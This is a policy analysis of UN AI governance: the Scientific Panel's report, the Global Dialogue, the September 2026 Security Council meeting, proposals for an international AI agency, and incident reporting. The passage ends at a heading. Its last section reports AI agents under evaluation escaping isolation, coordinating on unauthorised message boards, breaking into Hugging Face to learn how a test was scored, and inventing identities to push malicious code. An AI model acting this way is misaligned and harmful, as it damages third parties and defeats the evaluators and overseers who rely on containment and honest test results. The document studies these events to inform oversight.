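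The Panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not know whether faster work on single tasks will lead to faster economic growth, or how AI will affect overall employment. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the Panel says the extent of the danger is poorly understood. It also lacks good evidence on environmental effects, supply chains and the long-term effects of chatbots on society. It has only limited evidence on whether any governance instrument works, and plans a thematic brief on that question.

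The Panel's report shows signs of haste. According to the summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, compares with 1940 and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. The Panel also describes a rise in security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20–30 a month to 423, as a 1,000% surge, when the increase is at least 1,300%. Neither error changes a major finding, but outside reviewers would probably have caught both if given a few more weeks.

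### What "broad consensus" means

The report represents a "broad consensus" of the Panel's 40 members. According to its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement ("unilateral" is presumably an error for "unanimous"). The Panel published no votes or dissenting opinions, so readers cannot tell how many members support a given statement.

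The Panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, and the report's chapter on the economy does that well. It sets a forecast of less than 1% extra productivity over ten years beside a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. The report also gives reasons for concern about loss of control but, unlike the Safety Report, it gives no comparable account of what sceptics think.

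Members have since publicly differed in emphasis. At an event in New York in September, Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The Panel's next annual report would be more useful if it made this distinction for each finding.

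### Comparison with the Safety Report and the climate panel

The UN Panel is less like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than its name suggests. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments, and supporters of a scientific body for AI often look to it as a model.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them | The UK commissioned it under Bengio, and governments nominate advisers | Governments appoint the leadership |
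| Who approves the text | The members, by broad consensus | The writers, with Bengio ultimately responsible | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI | Climate change |
| Speed | One report a year, plus briefs | About one full report a year, plus short updates | A cycle of six to seven years |

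An assessment cycle like the IPCC's would be too slow to be useful for AI. If the length of the software tasks that agents can complete doubled every seven months, the slower of the Panel's two estimates, it would grow about a thousandfold over a six-year cycle. The AI systems described in the first draft would be obsolete before governments approved the final text.

Faster publication leaves less time for scrutiny, however. The IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review of its drafts. The UN Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and the Panel released the brief on the Hugging Face break-in as an "advance unedited version". That was a reasonable choice for an urgent subject, provided that the Panel corrects any mistakes later.

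Requiring governments to approve a summary makes it harder for them to disown, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the text. Approval at the IPCC has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The United States and China would surely fight over any sentence on chips or open-weight models. The UN Panel avoids that fight, but no government has committed to accepting its findings.

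According to Oweke, the Panel also differs from the IPCC in its rulemaking. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and preparing reports. Negotiators of the UN resolution could not agree on a full set of principles, so they adopted a vague text that does not settle how the Panel should write its own rules.

### One assessment or two?

There is a good case for merging the UN Panel with the Safety Report. Both need the same scarce experts, including Bengio, and their content overlaps. The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma, its finding that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and its judgement that existing governance instruments are insufficient. An official in a small ministry who has read the Safety Report will learn little about frontier risks from the Panel, and may waste time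 working out why some of the figures differ.

The Panel differs from the Safety Report in scope and membership. It covers schools, farms, languages and jobs, which matter more to many governments than loss of control does. It also has members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, who are more likely to notice when research from rich countries does not apply elsewhere. The UN's own answer to the charge of duplication is weaker. It calls the Panel "distinct and complementary" because its assessments are continuing, but the Safety Report's are too.

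Keeping both also protects against the failure of either. The Safety Report depends heavily on British support. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, well before the members' terms end. If the two merged inside the UN, the military exclusion would apply to the whole assessment, and a single vote could end it. A merged report outside the UN would lose the Panel's direct route to the Assembly.

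Two assessments are therefore worth the extra effort for now, but only if the work is divided better between them. The Safety Report has already narrowed its scope to make room for the Panel. The Panel could in turn rely openly on the Safety Report for frontier capabilities and spend its time on what the Safety Report leaves out.

### Funding and conflicts of interest

The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. In the resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to the preliminary report, the Panel could not have done its work without four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

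The Panel's preliminary report does not disclose how much each donor gave or on what conditions. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article by researchers in Tech Policy Press, argues that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. The article also criticises the Panel for not explaining how it decides on content when members disagree, or how it manages members' own interests.

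Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Barral's employer, Google DeepMind, develops frontier models, and the preliminary report cites the company's safety policy. Excluding everyone from industry would deprive the Panel of people who know how companies build these systems, so some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. The resolution requires candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their declarations up to date. It requires donors' contributions to be made public but not members' declarations, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

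The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. In its FAQ, the UN defends the Panel by stating that members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose their interests and do not submit their findings to the UN for approval.

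A tie to a donor does not prove that money changed a finding, and the Panel has been willing to criticize AI companies. In its report, the Panel criticizes them for controlling the evidence about their own products, and its first brief was about a serious failure at OpenAI. Donors could still influence which subjects the Panel studies, which outsiders would find much harder to detect. Disclosing such ties to the UN alone does little about this, because the report's readers have the greatest need to judge conflicts of interest.

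The Panel also depends on companies for evidence. Its account of how Anthropic's Mythos model found decades-old software flaws draws on pages published by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which used the model to secure Firefox. These pages may have been the best information available in July, but both organisations had an interest in how the work was portrayed.

The Panel is less clearly separate from the UN than governments intended. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. But that office coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising. Nine officials from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs. Three United Nations University employees helped with drafting, but they report to the Panel on content.

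The Panel could remedy much of this with little effort by publishing its members' declarations, the size and terms of each donation, and its rules for settling disagreements. On the day of the appointment vote, the British delegate asked for public operating procedures, but the preliminary report nearly five months later contained none.

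## UN political forums and the dispute over a global AI agency

The UN Panel can describe a danger, but governments have to decide what to do about it. They discuss AI at the UN in the General Assembly, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council, but have not agreed on a binding rule for general-purpose AI in any of these forums. Since September 2026 they have also openly disagreed about whether to create an agency to oversee the most capable models.

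### What the General Assembly agreed in 2024

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on helping developing countries with skills, infrastructure and institutions.

The American text has the firmer language on safety. The Assembly asks states to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", and encourages testing before release. The text doesn't specify how to measure such risks or who should check for them. Most of the rest is about closing digital divides and using AI for development. The Chinese text has even less on safety, but it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that suited China when American export controls kept the most advanced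 chips from it.

In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement whose five objectives cover digital divides, the digital economy, online spaces, data and the governance of AI. Besides agreeing to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, governments promised to help developing countries build and govern AI systems, and to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". This last promise is the Compact's main commitment on AI safety, and it has no deadline or measure attached.

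The same priorities shaped the Dialogue. Its stated purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to "closing the digital divides between and within countries". This order of priorities is reasonable for a government with few data centres and engineers, but it means that UN rules on frontier models amount to a few general phrases.

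Two UN agencies do more specialised work on AI. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and helps governments apply it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards, including benchmarks for testing AI, and runs the yearly AI for Good summit.

### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it. The United Nations (2026) set four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, AI divides, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights.

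Companies, universities and civil society groups took part with states. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. Governments then had two hours, and other participants had one hour. The afternoon sessions on opportunities and on divides ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

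The co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 organisations also attended. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, attendance was far wider than at the AI summits that began at Bletchley. But two hours gives each of 60 ministers only about two minutes, enough for little more than a prepared statement.

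Tanner and colleagues report that, on safety, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Some experts who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues two weeks later thought the debate had stayed abstract, while others valued it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance.

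The co-chairs found four areas where views were converging, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
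- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safety is therefore the only one of the four themes without a counterpart in this list. The list is closer to governments' priorities in the earlier consultations than to those of the other groups, most of which had put safety first.

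The Dialogue ended with a summary because its mandate is to share experience and discuss cooperation. Tammsaar told the Global Network Initiative that it had three phases: preparation, the meeting, and the co-chairs' summary and follow-up. A negotiated text would have required agreement among states that disagree about whether the UN should govern AI at all, and it would have excluded companies and civil society from the drafting. López and Tammsaar could instead summarize what they had heard without asking every government to approve each line. The drawback is that no government has committed to anything in the summary.

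The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. Under resolution 79/325, the session's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which would come closer to a negotiated result. It may be the last session. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly has not yet authorised another, while the Panel's members serve for three years. Guterres, the Dialogue's most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026.

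### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, as the Center on International Cooperation notes in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The meeting came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

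The Security Council deals with war and peace, so France had to explain why AI safety belongs there. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is a sound reason to discuss misuse, but it applies less clearly to loss of control, where there may be no hostile state or group for the Council to act against.

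Four outside speakers addressed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their proposals:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the UN Panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three main threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
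- **Sam Altman**, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe.
- **Dario Amodei**, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted verification systems, so that states could check one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
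- **Clément Delangue**, chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and he criticised narratives based on fear.

The two developers' appeals are striking because both companies would have to follow any resulting rules. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. The appeals may also be self-interested, since common standards could burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Delangue's support for open-source AI likewise fits his company's business of hosting open models. These motives don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason for governments to write the standards themselves.

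Few of the proposals would need a new agency, since existing bodies could keep a register of incidents or publish a standard test. Amodei's verification systems are the most demanding, because someone would have to carry out checks in competing countries.

Council members then gave their own positions:

| Country | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | National regulation, with international bodies limited to sharing best practices |
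| China | A global governance system based on consensus, as soon as possible |
| France | Common rules drawn up within the UN, and a global governance mechanism |
| Britain | A single set of global standards, pursued through its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Russia | Controls that each state decides for itself, and talks between governments by consensus |

White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that elected representatives should regulate AI for their own people, and that other countries should do the same. He pointed to American work with frontier developers on testing, so he was objecting to international authority rather than to testing. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security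 risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". The need to understand AI is a good reason to test models more, but a weaker reason to refuse to test them with other countries.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He asked countries to support open-source AI and said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reported that he also wanted technical standards and emergency measures. Fu insisted on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any country, including China, could block a standard it disliked.

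The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the developers had told governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent disaster (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). His choice of the G20 is practical because the United States and China both belong to it and no member has a formal veto. However, G20 statements are not binding, and the group works by consensus.

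### The call for an international institution

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration at the UN. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Many news reports wrongly described the declaration as the work of 22 countries. The countries represented include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

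The leaders asked companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is oddly placed, because only a government can make tests mandatory for companies that now volunteer for them. The third is more cautious than its reception suggested. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the declaration is not binding and doesn't create an agency or specify any threshold. It does not ask for a pause in development. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a laboratory or publishing a method that national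 regulators use.

The organisers have a stronger institution in mind. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers a body like the IAEA inside the UN system, but he wants to leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link with the UN, according to *AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of his interview with Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and the British G20 presidency would take up the work.

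Guterres welcomed the declaration on the day it appeared. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he urged member states to explore such an institution. His own post, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces, is slightly less direct. In it, he praised the two leaders for a declaration that asks states to do so. He had already told the Security Council in 2023 that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, naming the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as possible models. He cannot create such a body without a decision by member states.

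The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI considered a global AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend one at that stage. Besides the panel and the dialogue, its seven recommendations included an exchange on standards, a fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It added that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Supporters of an agency can now argue that this condition has been met, because AI agents have broken into real systems and companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models. Governments that oppose an agency can dispute this, because the advisory body did not specify how to judge whether the risks had become "more serious".

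### Lessons from nuclear energy and aviation

The basic case for an agency is that a dangerous model can harm people far from where it was trained, so no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. A state that imposes strict rules alone may also fear losing business to one that doesn't. If states could verify that others were following the same rules, each would have less reason to relax its own. Some people in the industry share this concern. In July 2026, staff from several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to help the world "pace" development, according to Fortune (2026).

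The IAEA, founded in 1957, shows how inspection can work between countries that don't trust each other. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. They plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

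An AI agency could copy these steps. A developer would declare its large computing clusters and training runs, and inspectors would compare the declaration with chip sales, electricity use and the computers' own records. They could then test the finished model. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make them.

An important flaw in the comparison with nuclear material is that a threshold for training compute, like the EU's, goes out of date as developers become more efficient, while eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. A trained model's weights are also a file that can be copied, unlike plutonium.

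The history of nuclear inspection shows how much inspection depends on politics. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China did not have to accept full inspections, although all five later opened some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency on similar terms would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. The IAEA gained wider powers in 1997, forty years after it was founded.

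The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a less intrusive model. It sets safety standards and audits whether each country's regulator enforces them, but it doesn't inspect airlines and cannot ground a plane. Its influence comes from its members, which can refuse flights from countries with poor oversight. An equivalent for AI would audit bodies such as the EU's AI Office, and members could restrict models from jurisdictions whose regulators failed the audit.

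This design would spare American developers from visits by foreign inspectors, so it has a better chance of American support than a nuclear-style agency. But it works only if there is a national regulator to audit. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The companies signed them voluntarily, and the executive order of June 2026 rules out a licence. An auditor could confirm that the tests took place, but not that a developer would have to act on the results.

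### Objections to an agency with powers to inspect

American refusal is the most immediate obstacle to a global AI agency. A new agency would almost certainly need a treaty, which binds only the countries that join it. The Security Council could not override the refusal, because the United States has a veto there. Without American consent, the agency's inspectors would have no right to enter the laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

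An agency could still have some leverage without the United States. Its members could make access to their markets depend on its tests, as the EU already does with its own law. The Netherlands, which signed the declaration, is also home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But many of these governments want American technology and goodwill. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU all joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains, in June 2026, three months before their leaders signed the declaration. They seem unlikely to cut off an American developer that refused an inspection.

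Critics also have good reason to doubt that inspectors would know what to look for, given the weaknesses that the UN Panel found in safety tests. An agency that certified a dangerous model as safe could do more harm than no agency, because governments would become less cautious. Inspectors would also have trouble finding a hidden training run, particularly if a developer spread it over several sites.

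Verification methods are still immature, which is an argument against giving a global AI agency strong powers today, but whether to start building one remains an open question. The methods are unlikely to improve unless somebody funds the research and tests them on real models. A technical body with no right to enter developers' premises could start by working with volunteers, and governments could give it more powers once the checks worked.

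The risk of fixing rules too early is easier to manage. A threshold for computing power written into a treaty in 2023 would already fit poorly, and amending a treaty takes years. ICAO avoids most of this problem by keeping its technical standards in annexes. Its council can change them by a two-thirds vote, and a country that can't comply must tell the others how its rules differ. An AI treaty could put its thresholds and tests in similar annexes.

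The danger that a global AI agency could be abused deserves more attention than it usually gets. An inspector with access to a model's weights could steal them for a government or a competitor. In 1999, American newspapers reported a similar abuse, that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. An agency that could also decide who may train a powerful model would concentrate power, and Bengio named concentration of power as one of the main threats from AI. Authoritarian members might use safety as an excuse to block models that answer political questions freely.

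Some of these dangers depend on the agency's design. Inspectors could run their tests on the developer's own computers, so that the model's weights stayed with the developer. An agency that could inspect and publish its findings, but not grant licences, would have much less power to abuse. Political interference would be harder to prevent, because governments would choose the agency's leaders and fund it.

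Others object because they want tougher action. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

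Spielkamp is right that an international inspectorate would take too long to set up. After agreeing in principle to the UN Panel in September 2024, governments took 11 months to settle its terms and another five and a half to appoint its members, even though the Panel has no power over anyone. An inspectorate would take far longer. Enforcing existing law is therefore the better option for the next few years, although the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a laboratory in California or Hangzhou uses only internally.

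Governments have meanwhile turned to promises that do not require a treaty. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Stubb joined the meeting by video.

### China's proposals and its talks with the United States

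China has supported the idea of a global institution for longer than most Western governments. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions within the UN about creating one. It has since put more effort into its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The 29 countries that signed the founding agreement include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

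Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, not as an inspectorate. It may help poorer countries with technology and training. It could also leave some countries following standards from Shanghai and others following those of the United States and its partners. Fu warned the Security Council about incompatible standards, though he blamed them on exclusive technology alliances.

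As long as the United States rejects global governance, China can also call for a worldwide system without having to say whether it would admit foreign inspectors to DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the United States changed its position, China would have to answer that question, and its preference for consensus would let it refuse inspections.

The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly. President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting, with AI on the agenda. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes one part of that week's diplomacy as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

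An agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents suits both governments. The United States accepts no authority above its own government, and China gains recognition as an equal. The United States and the Soviet Union set a Cold War precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and they signed their first limits on missiles the following year. However, other countries would hear about a dangerous AI incident only if one of the two governments chose to tell them.

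## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

In an incident report, a company or government describes what went wrong with an AI system so that others can check whether the same thing could happen to them. The OECD has written definitions and a standard form for such reports, and the EU requires some companies to file them. The UN has no reporting system, but its scientific panel has studied one incident in detail, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

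### Why companies need each other's reports

A company that sees a strange failure once may blame bad luck, but if several companies have each seen it once and share their reports, they can recognize a pattern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* makes this argument for countries too, saying that none of them sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern.

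On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its cyber tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (summarised in Wright, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code.

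In an earlier incident, between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only on 5 September. If it had been reported in June, other developers would have known that agents were setting up unauthorised message boards, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began a few weeks later.

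In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own requirement.

### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. To measure their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the internet, but they found ways to communicate and to get online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

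- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity causes an outage. It closes some gaps and resumes testing.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **11–12 July:** Agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
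- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects them to the Hugging Face break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

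The first public explanation was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said in its July disclosure that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got it. A developer that acted on the first account might have secured its answer keys without addressing the agents' main motive.

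METR's investigation is the best independent evidence, although OpenAI set its limits. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Their remit excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that the report notes every removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing decisions.

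### Incident or hazard?

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or harm to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
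- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so.

By these definitions, the case began as a hazard and became an incident. When agents first left messages for one another in May, they had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but they plausibly could. Once they entered Hugging Face's servers and took data, they had caused harm, at least to property. The hazard stage lasted about two months and was the most useful time to warn other developers, but few people even inside OpenAI understood what was happening.

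The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor could not have given that warning, because it relies on press reports, which software sorts and summarises. It produced at least two entries on the break-in. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), labels the case an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. The second, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), also labels it an incident, but adds harm to human or fundamental rights and mentions breaches of four other platforms. OpenAI gave a milder account in an update the same day, saying that the agents had used four individual accounts on four other services and that it had found no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

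Both entries carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the OECD's official views, so the organisation has not formally classified the case. The monitor is useful for following trends in newspaper coverage, but a researcher who used it to count incidents could easily count this one twice.

The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 is better suited to official use. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the system's data, model and task. If regulators in several countries built their forms on these criteria, a company could describe an incident once and the regulators could combine their data. A report is incomplete without the seven mandatory answers, but no company has to submit a report, and the OECD did not set a deadline.

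### Which EU deadline would have applied?

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an incident but generally requires worse harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act has no category for hazards.

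The EU code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It also gives serious cybersecurity breaches a deadline of their own, although the Act's definition doesn't mention them. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, when it made the connection to Hugging Face, the dates would have been these:

| Type of harm | Time allowed for the first report | Date in this case |
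|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | 25 July |
| Death | 10 days | Not relevant |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 4 August |

The five-day deadline fits best. The two-day deadline would apply only if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure and the damage was irreversible, which is doubtful because the company contained the attack within days.

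The starting date is more debatable, because the code does not say whether a company "becomes aware" when one employee notices something or when its leaders understand it. One team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and the security team dealt with an outage on 5 July. OpenAI says that the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. If only the leaders' understanding counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

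The first report can be incomplete, provided the company records what it doesn't yet know. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies must also report any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and any related patterns found in monitoring, which can include near misses. These requirements could have alerted the AI Office to the May and June activity, but only after a serious incident.

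### Did the duty cover a research model?

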